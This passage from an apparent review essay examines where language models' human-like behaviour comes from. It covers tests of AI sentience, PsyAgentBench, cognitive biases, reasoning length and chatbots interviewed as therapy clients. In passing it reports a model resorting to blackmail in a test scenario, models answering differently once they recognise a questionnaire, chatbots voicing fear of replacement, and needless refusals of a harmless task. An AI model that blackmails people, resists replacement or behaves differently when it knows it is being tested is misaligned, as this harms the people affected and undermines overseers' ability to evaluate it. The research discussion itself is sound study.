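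Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem, though they stress that nobody has to intend any deception. Their example is a robotic patient at Imperial College London, which shows pained facial expressions when trainee doctors press on it so that the trainees can learn how much force to use. Its designers programmed it to turn pressure into the expression that a person would typically show. That is enough to make the expression useless as a sign of pain, even though the designers weren't trying to convince anybody that it suffers.

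They argue that it also wouldn't help if a model kept bringing up its feelings unprompted. They imagine a user who asks for advertising copy for a soldering iron and gets a complaint about being treated as a tool. Their essay, including that complaint, would soon be in some model's training text.

Khadangi (2026) expresses the argument as a likelihood ratio in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*. Training on human writing raises the ratio's denominator, the probability that a model without experiences would talk convincingly about having them. Training a model to be a pleasant and responsive conversationalist can raise it further. As models get better at imitating people, their talk of feelings may therefore become more moving but less informative. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that behavior never conclusively proves consciousness in any creature, but that with language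 models we have a known and specific reason for doubt, because they acquired the signs of pain by imitating creatures in pain.

One remedy would be to test a model that was never trained on such talk. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, asks whether anyone could build a language model that describes features of consciousness without having been trained on anything close to them. That would be impressive evidence. But *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) points out that a model with no exposure to the language of consciousness presumably couldn't understand the test, while exposure to that language may invalidate the test. This is less of a problem for studies of framing, because a model can understand the outbreak problem without having been trained on Tversky and Kahneman's work.

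Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend the use of behavior as evidence about consciousness. They note that scientists can't read the relevant computations directly off a brain or a large network, and that scientists developed the leading theories of consciousness from people's behavior. To address the gaming problem, they propose that researchers estimate how often training alone would produce a behavior, discount the behavior accordingly, and concentrate on tests designed to detect a particular process. They would give little weight to fluent descriptions of experience, and they think current language models are very probably not conscious.

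This reply leaves most of the argument intact but corrects an exaggeration. Andrews and Birch write that a marker open to gaming offers no evidence at all, which is strictly true only if the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, meaning that the behavior is equally probable with or without sentience. If training makes a behavior common but sentience would make it slightly more common still, the behavior remains weak evidence of sentience. In practice, nobody knows how to estimate the two probabilities well enough to tell a ratio of 1.1 from a ratio of 1.

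Another reply appeals to the number of markers. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) argues that a system that mimics one kind of evidence won't automatically produce a consistent picture across five, and cites Andrews for the view that clusters of markers keep their value if they come from independent sources. If five independent markers are each four times as likely with sentience as without it, finding all five multiplies the odds of sentience by 4⁵, or 1,024. That multiplication is valid only if the markers are independent. A model may have learned all five from the same body of text, in which people who describe one sign of distress tend to describe the others. In that case, as with the ten framing studies, the five together may provide little more evidence than one.

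Evidence from inside the network would depend less on what the model writes. Both Birch and the joint essay recommend looking for deep computational features that a system can't acquire just by copying how people talk. They admit that current theories, which rest almost entirely on evidence from humans, can't yet identify those features. Andrews and Birch therefore want more research on animals such as octopuses, bees and crabs. If sentience evolved separately in several of these groups, whatever their nervous systems have in common may be essential to it. This plan is sensible, but slow for anyone who has to decide what to make of a chatbot now.

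Less is at stake with most human-like results, but gaming can still mislead someone interested only in fidelity. Although a stand-in is supposed to copy people, a poor imitator that has read about the experiment can reproduce the human result from memory. The model may well have read about the outbreak problem. If recall raises the chance that a poor imitator shows the framing effect from 0.2 to 0.8, the likelihood ratio for fidelity falls from 4.5 to 1.125, and the colleague's belief rises from 0.50 to 0.53 instead of 0.82.

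## How to tell what produced a human-like result

A researcher who suspects that a model shows the framing effect only because its training data discussed the outbreak problem can replace the disease with something nobody has written about and test whether the effect remains. If it does, the model probably isn't repeating a published result, but there are several other ways it could have come to answer as people do.

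### Four possible sources

The simplest explanation for a human-like result is recall, which requires the model to have read about the experiment. Imitation is another explanation, since a model that had learned from ordinary writing to respond to how a choice is worded would show a framing effect even if Tversky and Kahneman had never published their experiment.

People and models may also behave alike because they face the same problem and it has few good solutions. Dolphins descend from land mammals, but they are shaped like sharks because both need to move quickly through water. Similarly, any system that adds numbers digit by digit needs more steps for longer numbers, whether or not it learned arithmetic from a person. Finally, post-training can produce a human-like result by rewarding it, as when raters prefer an assistant that agrees with them.

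The four sources lead to different expectations when researchers change the experiment or the training:

| Source | The prompt hides what the experiment is | The content is new | The training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The effect shrinks or vanishes | The effect shrinks or vanishes | It vanishes if the training text leaves out accounts of the experiment |
| Imitation | It survives | It survives wherever people show it too | It is already there in the base model and depends on who wrote the text |
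| Shared problem | It survives | It survives if the new task makes the same demands | It appears even without human examples to copy |
| Post-training | It usually survives | It survives in situations like those that earned rewards | It is weak or absent in the base model and depends on the rewards |

In practice, the sources overlap. For example, post-training can strengthen a habit that the network first learned from human writing. Changing a study's content also hides its origin less well than it seems to, because a model trained on enough psychology may recognize a framing study about a warehouse as easily as one about a disease.

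### Naming the experiment

Bose found that one OpenAI model showed almost no framing effect until the prompt mentioned framing. The result comes from PsyAgentBench, a set of classic experiments that Bose released in August 2026. Each experiment has four versions, because the prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and the material is either taken from the textbook or invented with the same structure.

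One of them is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Several people secretly working with the experimenter all give the same wrong answer about which of three lines matches another line, and then the participant answers. About a third of participants go along with the group. PsyAgentBench puts five scripted wrong answers into a transcript before the model replies, and its invented version uses strings of symbols instead of lines.

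The model in Bose's framing result was gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Its results differed sharply between experiments:

| Experiment | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (% who follow the group) | 0 | 83 | 0 | 39 | about 37 |
| Anchoring (0 = ignores the number, 1 = repeats it) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
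| Framing (gap in points) | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 | about 50 |
| Sunk cost (gap in points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 |

The figures come from Bose, and each one for the model rests on 120 to 160 replies.

In the conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B seems to have acted the part of an Asch participant. When it went along with the group, it stated the correct answer first and then overrode it. If it had been reproducing the published result, its conformity rate would probably have been closer to a third than to 83 percent. It never conformed when the prompt left out the experiment's name, so it doesn't have a general tendency to follow a group on easy questions. But the name is also a hint about which behavior the researcher is interested in, so the result doesn't show that the model would have recognized the experiment on its own.

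A clearer sign of recall came from another model, Llama 3.3 70B, which hardly ever conformed until Bose added a sentence describing it as warm and cooperative. It then followed the group in 46 percent of the named textbook trials but only 4 percent of those with invented symbols. With the same description, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 97 percent of the textbook trials and 86 percent of those with invented symbols. Some of the difference between the models may come from ability, because the Llama models sometimes misjudged the symbols even without a group.

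In an anchoring experiment, people see an arbitrary number before they estimate a quantity, and their estimates drift towards it. gpt-oss-120B ignored the number when the question was about general knowledge and more or less repeated it when the quantity was invented. Naming the experiment made almost no difference. People's estimates also drift when they know something about the quantity, but the model showed no such partial shift. Bose points out that repeating the number may be sensible when the prompt contains no other information. The model could therefore resemble people on invented quantities because neither has anything else to start from. Questions about partly known quantities would be a better test, but Bose hasn't run them yet.

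The framing effect appeared only with the name, and it was larger on invented content (79 points) than on the outbreak problem (62 points). If the model were recalling the 1981 percentages, the effect should have been larger on the outbreak problem. But the model may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and reproduced that result with whatever material it received. The difference could also come from the particular scenarios, because Bose used only one of each kind.

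When the prompt didn't mention framing, gpt-oss-120B showed no framing effect and nearly always took the sure option under both wordings. That isn't typical of language models, since all six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study showed the effect with a prompt that didn't mention framing either. But those models answered without written reasoning, while gpt-oss-120B reasons first, which may explain its result.

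People show a sunk cost effect when they keep going with a failing project because they have already spent money on it. gpt-oss-120B showed no such effect, even when the prompt named the experiment, so naming a famous experiment isn't always enough to make a model reproduce the expected result. However, the prompt also described continuing as having poor prospects and stopping as more cost-effective, which nearly gave the model the answer.

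The fifth experiment asked the model to divide points between members of its own group and members of another. It refused in 14 percent of the unnamed textbook trials and 24 percent of the named ones. Describing the model as either agreeable or disagreeable reduced refusals to below 5 percent. Human participants rarely object to such a harmless task, so the refusals probably come from post-training. Bose's software at first recorded them as unreadable answers because they contained curly apostrophes. The remaining answers are also hard to compare across conditions, because each condition lost a different share of its replies to refusals.

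Only the conformity experiment used more than one model, so the contrast between the five experiments may be specific to gpt-oss-120B. Bose also hasn't tried a false label, such as telling a model that the conformity task is a study of anchoring. A model that identifies experiments from their structure should still behave like an Asch participant, but one that relies on the label should not.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

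Changing the prompt can't show when a model acquired a bias, so Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, changed the training instead. They used two base models with published training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each has its own set of instructions and answers for the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to produce those answers. They trained each model on both sets and repeated every combination three times with different random starting points, because chance alone can change a bias.

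They then measured 32 biases by comparing each model's answers to a neutral prompt and a slanted one. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks how much of a budget to allocate, and the slanted one first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 percent. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a bias in the direction expected of humans. If the biases come from the instruction data, models that share this data should have similar scores across the 32 biases. If they come from the base model, models that share a base model should have similar scores.

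Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues used a standard measure of how well items fall into given groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. It was 0.10 when models were grouped by base, 0.03 when grouped by instruction data and 0.01 when grouped at random. Even 0.10 means that the groups overlap a good deal. They found the same order in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

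The result supports Dearnaley's emphasis on the training text, but the base models showed hardly any bias on the three tests for which the researchers report scores before and after post-training. One of these tests measures whether a believable conclusion sways a model's judgment of logically valid arguments. T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original post-training, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their base. So the base seems to have determined the direction of the bias, and post-training made it visible. A base model may also score near zero because it is bad at answering questions.

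The two base models differ in design and size as well as in training text, so the experiment can't show which of these matters. It also didn't include training on human ratings or with rewards for correct reasoning. These parts of post-training may change a model more than training on a set of example answers does, and other studies link them to uniform answers and to choosing gambles by average payoff.

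Recall and imitation both come from the original training text, so swapping instruction data can't separate them either. Separating them would take two base models trained on the same text, except with every account of psychology experiments removed for one of them. Itzhak and colleagues didn't train any base models from scratch because of the cost.

### Hard problems and long reasoning

Copying is a poor explanation for some human-like results. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' written reasoning. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that problems that took people longer also led to longer reasoning, in seven types of task from arithmetic to puzzles with colored grids. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the average correlation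 for problems of the same type as 0.57, and the correlation between the averages for each type as 0.97. (The second figure is based on only seven pairs of averages.)

People who write out a solution don't normally record how many seconds each step took, so a network can't learn response times from ordinary text. Developers also didn't train the models to match those times. They rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to write longer reasoning where it helped. The match between reasoning length and response times would be well explained by people and models facing the same problems, because a harder problem requires more work from anyone who solves it in steps. De Varda and colleagues defend their result in a similar way. They claim that people and models are similar in how much work each problem requires, but not that they do the work in the same way.

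A model could still be copying the length of worked solutions. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, point out that training data pair harder problems with longer demonstrations, so a model may have learned how long its reasoning should look. They varied how much reasoning gpt-oss-120B wrote, and removed it in one condition, but accuracy changed little on five of six tasks. On 12 sums, the model also wrote about as much for single-digit numbers as for double-digit ones, while people took longer over the double digits.

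Hu and Wang gave two models problems that differed in one respect at a time, such as having three numbers to add instead of two. The harder version led to longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people down when the sums were in numerals but not when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120B showed the same difference. Hu and Wang think this match is too specific to come from a general habit of writing more on harder problems. But worked solutions also tend to be longer when they include a carry, so the result fits imitation of such solutions almost as well as it fits the idea that models and people face the same problem.

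Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested copying more directly in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. They studied six smaller models that had learned to reproduce the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason through rewards. The average correlation between reasoning length and human response times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. For the six smaller models, it fell from 0.53 before they learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 to 0.34 afterwards. They also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as before, and the extra length had little to do with which problems people find hard.

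Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the human-like pattern comes from rewards and not from imitation, but their figures support only part of this. Training six models to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning clearly didn't transfer the pattern, but the models already showed most of it beforehand, when the researchers just asked them to think step by step. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant from the same company, also showed most of it, at 0.56. Training with rewards may account for the rise from 0.56 to 0.64, but it can't account for the rest, which could come from worked solutions in the original training text or from the demands of the problems.

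Other studies have tested how far the match extends. Longer questions take longer to read, so length alone could produce a correlation, but *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) still found one after controlling for prompt length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that the parallel extends to dilemmas about moderating online content. But in *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, reasoning length generally didn't follow people's response times, except in OpenAI's o4-mini. The general mismatch makes sense because people judge a made-up word by its letters and sounds, while a model receives it as a few tokens, so they aren't really doing the same task.

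People and models also differ in when they stop. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed the data from the colored-grid puzzles. People who solved a puzzle spent about 27 percent longer on it than people who failed it. Models' failed attempts at a puzzle had longer reasoning than their successful ones, with more expressions like "wait" and "actually". Among the people who failed, the quickest quarter typically made 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter 79, so some seem to have given up early while others worked hard and still got it wrong.

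Wang explains the difference by what each side stands to gain from further work. Someone stuck on a puzzle could be doing something else, whereas a model that earns rewards only for correct answers has little reason to stop. This fits a shared problem rather well: people and models respond alike to the part of the task that is the same for both, its difficulty, and differently to the cost of continuing, which isn't. (Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the figures for models compare different models on the same puzzle.)

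### Chatbots as therapy clients

The therapy-client study is the hardest to interpret because all four sources could have contributed. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were psychotherapy clients. The researchers asked them questions from a list for therapists, on topics such as early memories and relationships, and then gave them psychiatric questionnaires. The chatbots described their training as a life story. No prompt had suggested that training was painful, but Gemini compared its early training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and called the people who had rated its answers strict parents.

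*AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*, The Decoder's account of the study's first version, reports that Gemini scored 38 out of 50 on an autism questionnaire with a threshold of 32, and the maximum of 72 on a questionnaire about shame and trauma. Claude refused to play the client.

Critics replied that the training text is full of therapy transcripts. Khadangi and colleagues accept that it contains therapy blogs, trauma memoirs and clinical questionnaires, and that this material explains how a model can sound distressed. They argue that it doesn't explain why the chatbots kept returning to the same few themes out of all the stories a client might tell.

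ChatGPT and Grok also answered differently when they recognized the questionnaires. When they saw a whole questionnaire at once, they often identified it and gave healthy answers. In its longest-thinking mode, ChatGPT scored 80, the highest possible, on a questionnaire about worry when the questions came one at a time, and 16, the lowest possible, when they came together. Gemini's scores stayed high in both cases. So knowing about a test can make a model less likely to report the symptoms the test looks for, as it did here, or more likely to give the expected result, as in Bose's conformity experiment.

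The revised version of July 2026 adds 525 controlled sessions. Coders who didn't know the conditions counted eleven themes, such as training, constraints, shame and the fear of replacement. The results narrow down the explanation:

- Starting a new conversation for every question left the themes at 96 percent of their usual level, so the chatbots weren't just elaborating on their own earlier answers.
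- Telling a chatbot that its account was wrong produced no detectable drop, although the correction itself mentioned training and punishment.
- A ban on technical vocabulary cut explicit references to training from 17 percent of answers to 1 percent, but paraphrases remained.
- In a job-style performance review with no therapist, half of the answers still mentioned training.

The interviewer's manner had the most striking effect. The researchers ended 100 of the sessions with the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety test scored from 0 to 21, where 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety. The average score was 13.1 with a warm therapist, 14.0 with one who reflected and reframed each answer, and almost zero with a neutral interviewer or one who declined to discuss feelings. The chatbots recognized the test in all 100 sessions, so recognition can't explain the difference. A warm therapist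 makes it more likely that the other speaker is a troubled client, and the network continues the conversation accordingly. This is what imitation predicts, and it would be hard to reconcile with a fixed level of anxiety in the model.

Khadangi and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the full set of results. They think the chatbots have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a recurring way of organizing answers around training, evaluation and constraint. They make no claim about feelings. They think a therapy script can't be the whole explanation, because the themes also appeared without a therapist, and that their own hypothesis fits nine of the ten results they list.

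But the results also fit the more mundane hypothesis that the chatbot is repeating facts about chatbots in a tone that depends on the interviewer. Developers do train, test and restrict chatbots, as several of the themes describe. A chatbot that presents itself as one has little else to say about its past, whoever is asking, and the interviewer's manner determines whether it describes these facts as a confession or in technical terms. In third-person answers, for instance, shame disappeared while references to limits and training remained. The researchers also emphasize that the themes were equally common in the first answer whether or not the chatbot kept its history, but it had no history yet at that point.

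Khadangi and colleagues suggest comparing a base model with the assistant made from it, which would show when the themes of evaluation and constraint appear. They also propose giving the models a different identity. Banaji's team did something similar when they told a chatbot that it was one of its rivals, and its preference shifted to that rival. If a chatbot playing a lighthouse keeper talked about storms and loneliness instead of evaluation and constraint, those two themes would belong to the assistant character and not to everything the network says about itself.

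### Changing the numbers inside the network

Researchers who can open a network have another option. To find out whether it has an internal representation of fear, they can have it read many passages about frightened people and many about calm ones, and record the internal numbers at some stage of the calculation. Subtracting the average for the calm passages from the average for the frightened ones gives a direction, v. While the network writes, they then replace its internal state h with

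h + αv,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. The prompt stays the same, so any consistent change in behavior must come from the intervention.

Experiments of this kind have changed how models deal with emotion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak and colleagues (2025) altered representations of how a person appraises a situation, and the emotions the models attributed to the person changed in the direction psychological theory predicts. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotions, and that altering them changed its preferences and how often it resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. Anthropic calls these functional emotions and says they don't imply that the model feels anything.

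Such results count against the idea that emotional language in a model is only stock phrases. If one internal direction affects both what a model writes about fear and what it does in an unrelated task, the model isn't just repeating remembered questionnaire answers. But these results don't rule out imitation. Dearnaley's theory would predict such representations, because a network that predicts stories well has to track which characters are frightened and therefore behave differently. An intervention shows what a representation does now, but finding out whether it came from human writing or from post-training requires comparing the network at different stages of training.

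A large α can push the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, and the resulting behavior is then weak evidence about normal use. The direction v may also capture other differences between the passages. If the frightened passages were more informal than the calm ones, v will partly represent informality. Researchers also need to check that other directions of the same strength don't have the same effect.

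A model's representation of fear also does not have to resemble a person's. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had five models and 20 people rate 766 words from spoken stories on ten aspects of meaning. Both sets of ratings helped predict how closely the brain activity of 22 listeners followed the storyteller's. The models' ratings differed most from people's on emotion, social content and whether a word refers to something alive. However, the study compared written ratings, and the models' internal representations could show a different pattern.

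For the therapy clients, the useful experiment would test whether the confession and the technical description draw on the same internal representation, and whether altering it changes both. Khadangi and colleagues leave this to future work on models that anyone can download. They tested ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini through the consumer products, which don't let outsiders see or change what happens inside the models.

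## Whether failures become rarer as models improve

Dearnaley expected failures of imitation to change and become rarer, or at least harder to trigger, as language models improved. Feuillade-Montixi wasn't convinced that researchers would see fewer of them soon, and thought larger systems would offer more to discover.

Dearnaley and Feuillade-Montixi meant different things by "better". If a better model is one that imitates people more accurately, Dearnaley's forecast is true by definition. Feuillade-Montixi meant how well researchers understand what they are training, and he saw no improvement in that. For a fair test, researchers need to measure improvement separately from how accurately a model imitates people, for example by its size, release date, training compute, or skill at predicting text.

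### A human error that came and went

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tracked one kind of error across OpenAI's early models. They used 150 newly written problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. It is tempting to answer that the camera costs 40 cents, but it costs 20 cents.

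| Respondents | Tempting wrong answer (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage (small) | under 5 | 15 |
| GPT-3 curie (medium) | 21 | 15 |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (large) | 80 | 5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0 | 96 |
| People | 55 | 38 |

The figures come from Hagendorff and colleagues. The smaller models mostly gave answers that fit neither column. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, it half-fills the cave on day 59. People are tempted to say 30, but the answer from babbage, one of the smaller models, was about 10. The largest GPT-3 models gave the tempting wrong answer more often than people do, and ChatGPT-4 never did.

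ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, which helps explain the change. But when the researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give only a short answer, it still got 88 percent right and gave the tempting wrong answer in only 10 percent of cases. Size, training text and post-training all changed between these models, so the table can't show which change removed the error.

Other biases have developed differently. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that models amplify people's social biases, and that these biases grow stronger with each model generation. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested six biases in seven models from four families. Only anchoring appeared in the human direction, and four of the other five leaned the opposite way in every model. A reversed bias is as much a failure of imitation as a missing one.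 Results like this support Dearnaley's expectation that the failures would change, but not the expectation that they would become rarer.

### Base models and Psych-201

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it better isolates the effect of post-training. In May 2026, Binz and colleagues did this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments. It contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101, the collection used to train Centaur.

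They measured fit with the negative log-likelihood, a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what a participant did. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a word existed and another if it didn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but then wrongly rejected "seaplane". A model that gave this mistake a 1 percent chance would have twice the penalty of one that gave it 10 percent. To fit well, a model therefore needs to assign mistakes about the same probability as the rate at which people make them.

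The best model, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, had an average penalty of 1.557, equivalent to a probability of 21 percent for each response. (This isn't comparable with Centaur's 64 percent on Psych-101, partly because Psych-201 includes tasks with a huge number of possible responses, such as free word association.) Newer generations of Qwen base models fitted people's responses better. The researchers' note on availability suggests that an older model came first only because Alibaba hasn't released base versions of its largest newer models.

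Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested base models under tighter control, using 85 networks with the same basic design and training text but different sizes and amounts of training. On Psych-101, fit improved steadily with computing power, which accounted for 97 percent of the variation along the best-performing combinations of size and training. They then examined whether, among 35 publicly available base models with up to 70 billion parameters, those with a lower penalty also predicted people's choices correctly more often.

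Scale helped with most tasks, but Ziems and colleagues don't expect it alone to help with at least a third of them. These include choices between gambles and a slot machine task in which the machines' payoffs are linked. They also trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on human choices. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on two comparison tasks, but not on four of the five tasks most resistant to improvement.

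Their forecasts for the other tasks need some caution. They estimate that about 40 times more computing power would raise the best accuracy on one slot machine task from 72 to 90 percent. This estimate assumes that the trend will continue far beyond the networks they trained, and that people are consistent enough for a model to predict 90 percent of their choices.

Improvement also depends on whom the model is imitating. Scores on standard benchmarks of general ability explained 60 percent of the differences between models in predicting Canadians' survey answers, but only 6 percent for Pakistanis. Ziems and colleagues found that this relationship tended to be stronger for places mentioned more often in the training text. Feuillade-Montixi's question of which humans a network imitates therefore matters even for base models.

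### The cost of becoming an assistant

Post-training made models fit Psych-201 worse in almost every direct comparison that Binz and colleagues ran, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average decline in fit (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for training on instructions, 0.14 for training in reasoning and 0.07 for training on images. The gap in fit between Qwen's base and instruction-trained models widened over time, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

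One possible explanation is that assistants are more deterministic, meaning that they put nearly all the probability on one answer. Suppose that 72 percent of people take the sure option in the outbreak problem. A base model that gives this option a probability of 72 percent has an average penalty of 0.59, while an assistant that gives it 96 percent has an average penalty of 0.93. If this were the only difference, the two models would still do equally well on a simpler score, the share of cases in which the model's top answer matches the person's. Both would score 72 percent, because both give the sure option the highest probability.

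Binz and colleagues calculated this score for experiments with a fixed set of options, and the assistants did worse on it too, so post-training must sometimes change which answer the model ranks first. Greater determinism may still contribute to the gap, but it can't explain all of it. The researchers had left out the layout in which the assistants normally receive a conversation, but that doesn't explain the poor results either, because adding it made the assistants' predictions worse.

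These effects are small. If the penalties followed a bell curve, a d of 0.16 would mean that a randomly chosen penalty from the assistant is higher than one from the base model about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap. The result is more convincing for its consistency across models than for its size, but the evidence that the gap widens over time comes from only one company's models. A wider gap also doesn't prove that newer assistants fit people worse than older ones, because the base models were improving at the same time.

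Telling the model about the participant hardly helped. The researchers began each transcript with an interview that gave details such as the person's age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect ranged from slightly harmful to slightly helpful (d = −0.02 to 0.02), even in experiments on how behavior changes with age. Perhaps the model got more information from the person's earlier responses, which it could already read, than from the description.

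Further training doesn't necessarily cause the loss. Centaur's extra training on human choices improved its fit on tasks outside its training collection by an average of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true benefit is plausibly between about 0.1 and 0.5.

Ordinary post-training can even improve fidelity when people behave much as a textbook says they should. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on how well they predicted people's choices. The base models won nearly ten comparisons for every one they lost in games with several rounds, such as bargaining and negotiation. The post-trained models did better on one-round games and lotteries, and in the opening round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people start close to the textbook solution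 but then reward cooperation, retaliate and adapt to earlier rounds. Training towards correct answers would therefore help a model predict the opening round but not how people respond to each other afterwards.

### When better prediction fits readers worse

Reading is the clearest case of a base model getting worse at matching people as it gets better at predicting the next word. Readers slow down at words they didn't expect. Researchers can estimate how unexpected a word is from its surprisal, which is again −log p, where p is now the probability the network gave to that word coming next. They then test whether adding surprisal to a statistical model that already accounts for factors such as word length improves its predictions of reading times.

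Until around 2022, networks that predicted text better also tended to match reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in 17 newer networks from three families. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories by pressing a key for each word, and from 10 people whose eye movements were recorded as they read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest network fitted the reading times best, and each larger one did worse.

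Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, later found that the fit usually peaks after about two billion tokens of training and then declines. That is very little by current standards. Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, according to Oh and Linzen (2025) in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*.

They attribute this to two kinds of memory. A network retains far more of its training text than a person could. Take the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo." If a typical reader would give "Tupelo" a 2 percent chance, its surprisal is 3.9. If a network gives it 90 percent, its surprisal is 0.1, which predicts that readers will pass quickly over a word that slows many of them down. The larger networks in Oh and Schuler's 2022 study did underestimate how long people spend on names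 and, to a lesser extent, on other nouns and adjectives.

The other difference is in short-term memory. A network can retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier, whereas readers forget. When a passage is repeated, networks predict each word with near certainty the second time, but people don't. Networks also underpredict the difficulty readers have with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Oh and Linzen suggest that a network may have enough memory to keep both interpretations open, while a reader commits to the wrong one and has to start again.

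If language models fit human reading times poorly because they lack human memory limits, adding those limits should improve the fit. Several studies have found that restricting a network to recent words, or making it give them more weight, does improve it. But Oh and Linzen also cite a study in which giving a network a fading memory made the fit worse, and they describe the evidence for their explanation as preliminary. They want experiments that test what each reader knows and remembers.

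This result doesn't contradict the logic of Dearnaley's argument, because training text records what writers wrote, not what readers expected. A biographer of Elvis knows where Elvis was born, but a reader may not. A network can therefore get worse at modelling the reader as it gets better at imitating the biographer.

The larger networks may still contain the information needed to predict reading times. A network calculates in layers, and researchers can extract a provisional next-word prediction from each one. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) found that predictions from the inner layers of larger networks matched people as well as those from smaller networks, or better. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found that the internal numbers in early layers predicted how long the eyes first rest on a word better than surprisal did, though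 surprisal was still better at predicting the total time spent on it. So the failure may come partly from using only the network's final prediction, which training has pushed towards the correct word.

### Larger and newer assistants

Comparisons between assistants give mixed results. Scores on SimBench rose with model size, but Hu and colleagues found that each additional equal gain required multiplying the number of parameters again.

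*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit from size. Twelve assistants took 30 tests based on studies of how people think and act when their privacy or security is at risk. Average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 50, ten points below the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. The GPT-5 models averaged only three points more than the GPT-4.1 models, and longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5. On the tests of behavior, the average was 56, only six points above what a model would score if it ignored the experimental change completely.

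In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve small models play games against copies of themselves. One was the 11–20 game that Anthis and colleagues discuss, in which a player gains by asking for one point less than the opponent. The table shows results for four sizes of Qwen3. The distance is how far the model's choices would have to move on average to match people's, as a share of the game's nine-point range.

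| Model | Distance from people in the 11–20 game | Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | Share given to a common pool, first round | Share given, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.637 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.218 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.062 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| People | 0 | 0.20–0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

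In the 11–20 game, the smallest model's choices were off by almost six points on average and the largest model's by about half a point. Bin Tareaf reports no comparable ordering in the other games, which is slightly too strong, because the last-round contributions in the table also approach the human level as the models get larger. But the largest model starts much too low, and the larger of the two Qwen2.5 models is further from the human level than the smaller one. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma shows no ordering by model size.

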